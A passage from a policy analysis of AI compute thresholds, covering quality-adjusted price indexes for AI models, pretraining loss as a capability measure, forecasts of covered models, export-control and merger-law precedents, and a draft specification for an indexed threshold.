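Here s is a model's score on a benchmark, θ is the model's capability and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The factor a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ten anchor benchmarks, run on both older and newer models, linked the generations on one scale. Zhu then regressed the logarithm of price on θ and a dummy for each month, over rolling 13-month windows.

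From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model indexes fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). The hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89). Sellers hardly ever cut the price of an existing model. They introduced better ones at similar prices, much as Intel did with microprocessors.

The size of the fall depends on how the index handles uncertainty about capability. Zhu's chosen method draws 20 plausible values of θ for each model and averages over them. One alternative moves the least certain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month. The other treats every estimate as exact.

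A larger problem was that six of the nine anchors Zhu could check behaved differently for models released in different years. This could happen if newer models had seen the test questions in their training data, which would raise their scores without making them more capable. Zhu re-estimated the whole scale without those six.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
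| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible values (Zhu's chosen method) | −0.51 (−40%) | −0.34 (−29%) |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average | −0.75 (−53%) | −0.35 (−30%) |
| Every estimate treated as exact | −0.89 (−59%) | −0.38 (−32%) |

The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two scales. But the annual rate dropped by 0.40 under the second treatment and 0.51 under the third. The drop of 0.17 under the first is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

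A price index needs the distances between models as well as their order, and two scales can rank models almost identically but differ by a factor of two in the value they give an improvement. If every estimate is treated as exact, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations over the 18 months with all ten anchors, and by 1.55 without the suspect six. But removing those six lowered the median price that buyers appeared to pay for each standard deviation from 1.00 to 0.48 in log price, which cut the measured value of the improvement by about half.

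Estimates of F(q, t) are partly protected from this problem. Finding the fewest operations that reach a fixed capability requires knowing only which models are at or above that level, and a correct ranking is enough for that. But the estimate depends on a single model, the one that reached the level with the fewest operations, and that model may be an outlier. A regression uses all the models, so it is less sensitive to outliers, but it depends on the spacing of the scale. A regulator would do well to calculate both and distrust any adjustment for which the two results differ widely.

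The timing of the fall in Zhu's index is also a reason to avoid frequent updates. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 alone accounted for about a third of the February fall, and GPT-5 nano for more than two fifths of the September fall. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. An agency that started its comparison a month later would have found an annual fall of 0.43 instead of 0.51.

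The data also do not establish that the price of a completed task fell. A newer model may cost less per token but generate many more tokens before it answers, so its price per task may not fall along with its price per token. Every interval that Zhu calculated for the change in price per task included zero, mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. A separate Epoch AI study estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on that study's cost frontier, so they neither support nor contradict that estimate.

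### Why another index fell by 70%

The study by Zhang and colleagues that discusses how firms write off their chips also reports that the quality-adjusted price of using AI models fell by about 70% a year. That is a logarithmic decline of 1.20 a year, more than twice Zhu's 0.51 and above the highest central estimate in the table. Both studies attribute the decline to the arrival of new models. Zhang and colleagues found that the posted prices of continuing models, weighted by use, did not fall.

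The gap most likely comes from the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues study models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between companies' models by changing a line of code. They describe these buyers as the most sensitive to price and capability. Zhu gives every price listing equal weight, apart from an adjustment for models with several settings, so a model that almost nobody uses can count as much as a popular one.

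Zhu's own check supports this. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter in 2025, the unweighted hedonic index fell by 1.94 log points a year, or 86%. Weighting by tokens raised the fall to 3.07 log points, or 95%. The popular models in that marketplace evidently got cheaper for their quality much faster than the average listing did. Zhang and colleagues' data also cover a different period, from February 2024 to October 2026, but a longer window is unlikely to explain a faster fall, since Zhu's index fell by only about a quarter of a log point a year from February 2024 to July 2026.

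The capability scales also differ. Zhang and colleagues relied on one organisation, Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on every model. Zhu combined scores from many sources, and a quarter of them came from the models' own developers. Given how much Zhu's rate moved when six benchmarks dropped out, the choice of scale alone could account for a good part of the difference between the two rates.

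Neither figure measures the cost of training. The price of using a model includes the seller's profit and depends on how efficiently chips run models, which has improved much faster than their training performance. Companies can also cut this price by distillation, although someone still has to pay for training the large model. The cost of using a model with the test performance of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, but *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) warns that this older figure is not directly comparable with estimates of training efficiency. An agency that had applied that fall to a $100 million training threshold would have lowered it to about $360,000.

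### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. It has no maximum score that models could reach in a year or two, and it is the quantity that scaling laws predict. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a shared measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use.

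OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own computer code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

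A regulator could in principle convert these figures into effective compute. Under a common form of scaling law, loss approaches a floor, L₀, as compute grows, and the compute equivalent of moving from loss L₁ to a lower loss L₂ is

((L₁ − L₀) / (L₂ − L₀))^(1/α)

The exponent α describes how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. A fall in loss therefore implies some increase in compute, and dividing that by the actual increase in operations gives the gain in algorithmic efficiency. But nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. With an invented α of 0.15, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using 21 times as much compute if the floor is 0.5, and 82 times as much if it is 0.6. The estimate depends more on the guessed floor as the models' loss approaches it.

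The calculation also needs the number of operations used to train each model, which a curve of loss against time does not show. The sudden fall in 2026 could come from better methods, larger runs or both. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post by a pseudonymous commentator, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and extra compute at once. If so, an agency that estimated progress from the curve would have recorded almost none for two years and a huge jump in the third. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's founders said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. This gives only an upper limit for most of those models, while the calculation needs a figure for each one.

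In December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set out the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. The figures that accompany the objection are striking. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them alongside scores on a capability index:

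| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

An index that used loss as its measure of quality would rate GPT-4o and o3 nearly the same and GPT-4.5 above both. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with almost the same loss. Laws such as SB 53 count the operations used in reinforcement learning, so a developer's total would include those operations, but the index would not measure the gains from them.

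The gap between the two scales has since reversed. In 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models broke sharply from its trend while two capability indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. An agency using loss would therefore have concluded that progress was slow until early 2026 and then very fast, while one using either index would have seen no such break.

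Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the measured value by changing how they train a model or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. Developers could use the same method against a threshold adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Evidence of rapid progress would lower the threshold, so a developer that wanted to stay below it would benefit from making its models look worse. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and retrain models to bring out hidden capabilities.

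Comparisons between companies need a common test as well. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score, and that OpenAI changed its method of splitting text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build one dataset for everyone. It would have to stay secret, or it would end up in the training data, as Zhu suspected had happened with the benchmarks.

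Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This objection is weaker if loss is used as a measurement rather than a limit. If an agency used loss only to estimate progress in the main training run, and a capability index for the finished model, no developer would have to stop at a particular loss. The agency would still have two rates of progress, and the gap between them would be a reasonable indication of its uncertainty.

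## How coverage drifts when the line stays still

A law that covers training runs above 10^26 operations can keep that number for years while the set of models it covers changes. Suppose a developer has $30 million for a run. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the money buys 3 × 10^25 operations, and the law does not apply. If the price falls to $0.30, the same budget buys 10^26, and the developer reaches the threshold without spending more. Now suppose the price stays at $1, but new methods let the developer use 3 × 10^25 operations to match the capability that used to take 10^26. The law still does not cover the developer's model.

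Cheaper compute brings more developers over a fixed operations threshold, while better methods let capable models stay below it. Both can happen in the same year. A regulator who counts only the covered models will notice the new developers but miss the capable models below the threshold.

### What cheaper hardware changes

A run of 10^26 operations produces the same model whether the chips were cheap or expensive. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that hardware progress lets more developers cross a threshold but does not change what a given amount of compute can do. Better algorithms let the same compute do more, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because the law then burdens developers who have fewer resources, and supervision costs more.

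They criticize the AI Act's wording on the same grounds. Article 51(3) lists both better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but more efficient hardware is no reason to think that a model trained with 10^25 operations has become more dangerous. They would also have preferred the Act to count "operations" instead of floating-point operations, because a developer that switched to integer arithmetic could do the same amount of work and have a lower total under a literal reading of the Act. The American laws avoid this by counting both integer and floating-point operations.

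The Act's comparison with the most advanced models is another source of drift. Heim and Koessler read it as a moving standard, since a legislature that meant the models of a particular date would probably have named the date. On that reading, the Commission should raise the threshold as the leading models grow. If the aim is instead to keep covering a fixed level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

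Cheaper hardware can increase risk without making any individual model more dangerous. Heim and Koessler count the number of malicious actors among the reasons to adjust a threshold. If 20 developers can afford a run that only two could afford before, there is a greater chance that one of them is careless or hostile. A regulator could reasonably respond to cheaper chips by keeping the threshold where it is and hiring more staff.

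They also suggest that better algorithms help less wealthy developers cross the threshold. This link is weaker, because 10^26 operations cost the same however well a developer uses them. It holds if better software raises utilisation, or if better results attract investors.

More models cross the threshold mainly because training budgets are growing. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold each year. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year, budgets must grow by a factor of about 3.1 to account for the rest. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper compute then accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. Even a perfect price index would therefore explain only a small part of the rise in the number of covered models.

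### Five years with the same number

To compare the possible lines, start with a run of 10^26 operations that costs $100 million. Assume that a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year, that better methods make each operation worth three times as much each year, and that consumer prices rise by 3%. After t years:

cost of 10^26 operations = $100 million / 1.3^t

operations bought by an inflation-indexed $100 million = 10^26 × (1.03 × 1.3)^t

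operations needed for the original capability = 10^26 / 3^t

All three lines begin at the same point. After five years they are far apart:

| What the law holds constant | Line in operations | Cost of reaching it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of operations | 10^26 | $27 million |
| Dollars, indexed to consumer prices | 4.3 × 10^26 | $116 million |
| Capability | 4.1 × 10^23 | $0.11 million |

A developer that spends $50 million in year five gets 1.9 × 10^26 operations. The fixed operations line covers that run, but the indexed dollar line does not. Another developer spends $5 million and gets 1.9 × 10^25 operations, so only the capability line covers its run. Training the same model with year-zero methods would have taken 4.5 × 10^27 operations, 45 times the original threshold.

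The result depends heavily on the rates. In the next table, the low rate for prices, 1.1, is roughly how fast the contract price of an operation fell between early 2024 and late 2026. The high rate, 1.45, is Epoch AI's estimate for chip purchases from 2023 to 2025 in ordinary dollars. The low and high rates for algorithms are the ends of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Inflation stays at 3%.

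| After five years | Low rates | Middle rates | High rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly gain in operations per dollar | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.45 |
| Yearly gain from better methods | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of 10^26 operations | $62 million | $27 million | $16 million |
| Indexed dollar line, in operations | 1.9 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 7.4 × 10^26 |
| Constant-capability line, in operations | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
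| Cost of reaching constant capability | $1.9 million | $110,000 | $2,000 |

Between the low and high rates, the cost of crossing the fixed threshold differs by a factor of four, and the cost of reaching the original capability differs by a factor of nearly 1,000. Most of the larger difference comes from uncertainty about algorithms.

The high column is hard to believe because it implies that 64 H100s could match today's 10^26-operation model in about six days. Researchers measured these gains over a few years, partly on the largest runs, and some of the biggest gains shrink at small scale. Compounding the measured gains for five years probably exaggerates how far a capability line would fall.

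At the highest published rate, 60 times a year, a single H100 would need only about five minutes, which is absurd. A commenter on the forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* attributes that rate mainly to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next models to reach the same level then look enormously more efficient. This is a problem for an operations threshold, which would cover the wasteful model and could exempt its efficient successor. But a developer can eliminate the same waste only once, so the rate should not be compounded.

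Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations initially costs $10 million under the same assumptions. Five years later, it costs $6.2 million at the low rates, $2.7 million at the middle rates and $1.6 million at the high rates.

### Forecasts of covered models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed the legal thresholds. They assume that the total computing power available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

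Kumar and Manning then divide this training compute among models of different sizes. In Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of the compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest used about 9%. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues, then fill each size band with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out. They repeat the simulation 1,000 times with different growth rates and different shares for the largest model.

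The largest model's share of the year's training compute matters because it limits how many developers can train at that scale. If one run takes half of the compute, at most two developers can do so that year. If it takes 5%, at most 20 can.

| Models | 2026, median (90% interval) | 2028, median (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^25, total by year's end | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
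| Above 10^26, total by year's end | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27, total by year's end | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row describes a frontier-relative threshold, which is set as a fraction of the largest training run to date. Its median stays between 14 and 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Over the same period, the yearly increase in the median for the fixed 10^25 threshold grows from 22 models to 48.

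A threshold that keeps the workload steady can exempt increasingly capable models, however. In the median forecast, three models exceed 10^28 operations by the end of 2028, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would be above 10^27. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times California's threshold, would be exempt, even though better methods would by then make it far more capable than a model trained with the same compute today.

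Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. The test provides limited support because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. The intervals also don't account for a bias in the data. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited, widely used or expensive to train, so the forecasts probably undercount models well below the frontier. This bias will affect the 10^25 figures more each year, as the leading models move further above that threshold.

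A law could cover more or fewer models than these totals. The forecast includes Chinese models that their developers may never offer in Europe or America, and image and video models that the AI Act may not treat as general-purpose. It leaves out companies that may acquire duties by modifying someone else's model.

Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The first figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026 if "by 2027" means the start of that year, but well below their median of 47 for the end of 2027 if it means the end. Either way, a threshold that no model on the market had crossed when the Biden administration chose it in 2023 would cover hundreds within a decade.

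The forecasts are hard to check against 2026 because the last actual counts Kumar and Manning give are from April 2025, when about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations and two exceeded 10^26. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. Extrapolating that pace gives about 90 models by December 2026, inside the forecast range of 51 to 119. For 10^26, two models are too few to extrapolate from, and in December 2026 an Anthropic founder gave reason to doubt outsiders' estimates of which models exceed the threshold.

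### Sacks and McCandlish on 10^25

When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October with its threshold of 10^25 operations, David Sacks asked whether that was still the frontier. In the post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, he wrote that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed line, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that the rules would reach small firms with less capable systems, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily.

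At November 2026 rents, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $8 million to $12 million, which a well-funded startup can already raise. About 1,400 B200s could finish it in 90 days, training in 16-bit format at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's *frontier labs dont use most ai compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. It also suggests that their share could grow a lot within a few years, which would slow the arrival of newcomers at this scale.

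The claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to defend. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 worldwide by the end of 2026, and even their high forecast for 2028 is 306, with some of those models coming from the same few companies. Lowering an American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly triple the number of models above it, from 24 to 77 by the 2026 median forecasts. And if the bill keeps the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June framework, a startup could train a model above 10^25 without becoming subject to the bill.

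The threshold's effect on a small firm also depends on the duties it triggers, which may grow. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and for independent testing throughout training and deployment. Such duties would impose fixed costs, which would strengthen Sacks's objection more than short reports do.

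The doubts about 10^26 stem from a 4 December post by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief architect of Anthropic, reported by 机器之心. He wrote that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models need. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, he said, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, and many had used far fewer. McCandlish supports a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

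If the figures are right, a threshold of 10^26 misses most of the year's releases from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it could still apply to the company, because one model above the threshold is enough. But any report on the models below it would be voluntary.

The disclosure weakens the case for raising Europe's threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended moving it to 10^26, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That change would remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the 2026 Claude models, although the Commission could still designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

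Sacks's figure of 10^27 and McCandlish's of less than 10^26 can both be true, since the largest models may be far bigger than the typical release, but they have different implications for coverage. A threshold of 10^25 is two orders of magnitude below the largest models by Sacks's figure, but less than a factor of ten below the Claude models that McCandlish describes, which advanced the frontier in 2026.

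A lower threshold would also help for only a limited time. At the middle rate of algorithmic progress, a developer will need only 10^25 operations in about two years to match what takes 10^26 now. That tenfold reduction takes 3.3 years at the low rate and 1.3 years at the high rate. A test based on developer size would also miss small developers with highly capable models, and better methods will make such developers more common. McCandlish accepts that gap to spare small firms. A threshold of 10^26 spares more of them but also exempts capable models built by the largest companies.

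### What the undisclosed figures leave unknown

McCandlish did not say which models were below the line or by how much. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that several versions of Claude Opus used less than 10^26 operations and that the larger Fable and Mythos models used more. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this. "Far fewer" than 10^26 might mean fewer than 10^25 for some models, and Anthropic's own proposal would then not cover them.

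Nesov's guesses also show that the number format can decide whether the law covers a model. His earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models was 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit format. After the disclosure, he suggested that Anthropic had trained them in 16-bit format with about half as much hardware, which would mean roughly a quarter as many operations, or 7.5 × 10^25. The same hardware could have performed about 1.5 × 10^26 in 8-bit format. So an outsider who knows the cluster's size and the run's length may still not know whether the model is covered.

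It is also unclear whether Anthropic's figure includes synthetic data, abandoned runs or any larger teacher model. According to backslashN, McCandlish later confirmed that it includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. Nesov suspects that Anthropic builds some versions by continuing to train an earlier one. Suppose a base model takes 8 × 10^25 operations and each of two later versions adds 1.5 × 10^25. Each stage is below the threshold, but SB 53 adds later training to the original run, so the second update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

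backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26. By these guesses, about a year of better methods has cut the compute needed for such a model from three times the American threshold to roughly the threshold.

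Regulators can't settle such questions much better than forum commenters can. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. A regulator with a legal right to the records could learn more, but the public counts would still depend on guesses.

The forecasts and McCandlish's statement are also limited to released models. The charts Kaplan published the same day include three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Anthropic has not said how many operations it used to train any of the three.

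## Designing an index and an updating rule

Regulators who want to correct a threshold for drift first have to decide what purpose it serves. Sparing small firms, covering capable models and monitoring the leading developers are all reasonable purposes, but each needs a different index, and these indexes can move the threshold in opposite directions.

### Matching the index to the purpose

To spare small firms, a law should hold the cost of crossing the line constant in purchasing power. A dollar threshold D then follows a consumer price index, written CPI:

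D_t = D_0 × CPI_t / CPI_0

The subscript 0 marks the base year and t the current year. For an operations threshold F, the agency divides the indexed sum by the price per delivered operation:

F_t = D_t / p_t

To catch every model above a fixed capability, the agency divides the original number of operations by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year:

F_t = F_0 / A_t

A dollar threshold with the same aim is the cost of capability, p_t × F_0 / A_t. A regulator who mainly wants to watch the leaders can use a frontier-relative threshold, which is a fixed share k of the largest run to date, M:

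F_t = k × M_t

The table shows each threshold after one year, starting from 10^26 operations and $100 million and using the middle rates from the previous section. The largest run starts at 10^27 operations and grows fourfold, and k is one tenth.

| Purpose | Line after one year | Cost of reaching it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spare small firms | 1.34 × 10^26 | $103 million |
| Catch a fixed capability | 3.3 × 10^25 | $26 million |
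| Watch the leaders | 4 × 10^26 | $308 million |

The purchasing-power line exempts larger and more capable models every year. The capability line instead soon reaches small developers, and it depends on A, which has no agreed method of calculation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that effective compute does not account for new protective measures, which might make a once-dangerous capability safe enough to exempt.

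The frontier-relative line depends on a figure that developers keep secret, and a single wasteful run can raise the line for everyone. If one company goes from 10^27 to 10^28 operations, the line rises tenfold. A regulator could reduce this sensitivity by using the median of the five biggest developers' largest runs, so that one company's jump would have little or no effect.

A legislature needs the price per operation to set an operations threshold only if it aims to spare small firms. It might also want a dollar threshold that always buys the same number of operations, which it would get by multiplying the initial threshold D_0 by the price ratio p_t / p_0. This has the same effect as a fixed operations threshold, so the law might as well state the number of operations and omit the index.

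Raising a threshold of 10^26 operations by 34% for cheaper chips and inflation, then dividing it by three for better methods, gives 4.5 × 10^25 operations. This combined threshold holds neither purchasing power nor capability constant, so a legislature that wants to hold both constant needs two tests.

### Export limits on computers

American export controls in the 1990s relied on a threshold much like today's. An exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. The unit was the MTOPS, a million theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, record how often the government changed the limit:

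| Date | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, or about 73% a year. The government based it largely on what manufacturers were about to sell. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the President set the August 2000 limit at 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001. The 2002 limit matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips.

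Buyers could also get around the limit by linking ordinary computers. A government advisory committee reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set 15 months later. By law, the President had to assess every potential military use of computers up to the new limit, but the August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 uses that a government-sponsored study had identified. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) and *Export Controls* (2002) find the justifications for the next two increases inadequate as well.

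The unit, MTOPS, also went out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in bulk for multimedia. Counting these operations overstated the processors' scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two. AI laws that count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one have a similar weakness.

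A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor benchmark, but the government kept it for another ten years. One likely reason is that Congress had written the measure into a defence act for 1998. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but he kept them because the act required it. The House of Representatives voted against repeal in 2003, by 217 to 207.

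The new unit counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. A computer's score is its peak speed multiplied by 0.9 if it is a vector machine, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it is not. The limit of 0.75 therefore corresponded to about 0.83 trillion operations a second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for any other. The bureau had also considered formulas that included memory or the links between processors, but these were hard to define or needed more of the manufacturers' confidential data. A regulator who wants a better measure of AI chips would also have to choose between accepting these difficulties and keeping a simpler formula.

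Changing the unit did not improve how officials chose the number. GAO's *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not establish why officials had picked 0.75, because they had not documented the steps. They had relied partly on the Top500 list of supercomputers, whose data are self-reported. Of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now go to countries such as China without a licence. The Defense Department replied that assessing every military use was impractical when the technology changed so fast. Officials raised the new limit too, after a 2011 report to Congress, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

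Two details of the 2006 change are useful for AI laws. To convert some of the old limits, officials found a chip whose old rating matched the limit, calculated its rating under the new metric, and made that the new limit. For example, they used the Intel 386 to convert a limit of 6 MTOPS to 0.00001 weighted teraflops. They also found a limit of 500 MTOPS in a procedural rule that their predecessors had repeatedly forgotten to raise. An AI law should state its threshold once and have every other provision refer to it.

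### Merger thresholds

American merger law updates its thresholds by formula. Companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before certain large mergers. The basic threshold was originally $50 million, and FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) raises it to $133.9 million. The increase follows gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country's residents produce:

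threshold = $50 million × GNP in the latest fiscal year / GNP in fiscal 2003

The FTC has no discretion under the U.S. Code. The Commerce Department determines GNP, and the FTC must publish the adjusted figures by 31 January. They take effect 30 days after publication. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that the new figures apply to deals closing on or after 17 February. Because the FTC always calculates from 2003, a mistake in one year's threshold does not carry over into the next.

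The formula can also lower a threshold. A related rule, which restricts who may sit on the boards of two competing companies, applied in 2020 to companies with more than $38,204,000 in capital, according to Mondaq. After the economy shrank that year, the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2021) cut the figure to $37,382,000. Changes in the underlying statistics can also delay updates. The FTC once published its figures late because the Commerce Department had revised how it calculated national output.

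Merger law also matches each index to its purpose. The thresholds follow GNP, so a deal has to be large relative to the economy to require a filing. The filing fees follow consumer prices and can only rise. Since fiscal 2022, the GNP formula has raised the fee brackets by about 17%, while the fees have gone up by about 9%.

The merger formula, which is tied to GNP, is predictable and costs little to run, and no merging company can noticeably change GNP. The revenue tests in AI laws could use the same formula unchanged. A $500 million threshold set under it in 2003 would now be $1.339 billion. Compute prices are less suited to a simple formula because they can change quickly and a few large sellers can influence them. The merger threshold rose by 6% this year, while chip rents can move much further within weeks.

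### A specification

No official statistic measures the price of training compute, so a law that relied on such a statistic would have to provide for its creation. The specification below, with suggested numbers, suits a law that states its threshold in operations and is meant to keep the cost of crossing it constant after inflation.

| Element | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Unit priced | 10^18 useful operations from a complete cluster, counted as the law counts them |
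| Data sources | Contracts of at least six months for 1,000 to 20,000 chips, and a standard training task run on each type of chip |
| Reporting duties | Sellers report contracts every quarter; developers with runs above a tenth of the line report chip-hours, operations and number formats |
| Formula | F_t = 10^26 × (CPI_t / CPI_0) / (p_t / p_0) |
| Weights | Chip-hours under contract, with no seller above 25% |
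| Base date | The average of two full years |
| Publication | 1 October, in force from 1 January |
| Revisions | Affect the next calculation but never a line already published |
| Limit on yearly change | The line may rise by at most half or fall by at most a third, with the rest carried forward |
| Date that fixes a run's status | The first day of the main run, for all versions trained from it in the next two years |

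The index covers clusters of 1,000 to 20,000 chips because it should measure what developers near the threshold pay. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations in 16-bit format needs about 14,000 B200s. The biggest laboratories sign much larger contracts on terms that a startup cannot get. If too few developers near the threshold rent their chips, the agency can add owned clusters at their user cost.

The agency calculates the price by dividing total spending by total operations:

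p = Σ (rent × chip-hours) / Σ (useful operations per chip-hour × chip-hours)

Suppose that developers rent only H100s and B200s, with the following invented rents and quantities:

| Chip | Useful operations per hour | Base year | Next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 1.42 × 10^18 | 60 million hours at $2.40 | 30 million hours at $2.20 |
| B200 | 3.24 × 10^18 | 40 million hours at $5.00 | 70 million hours at $4.60 |

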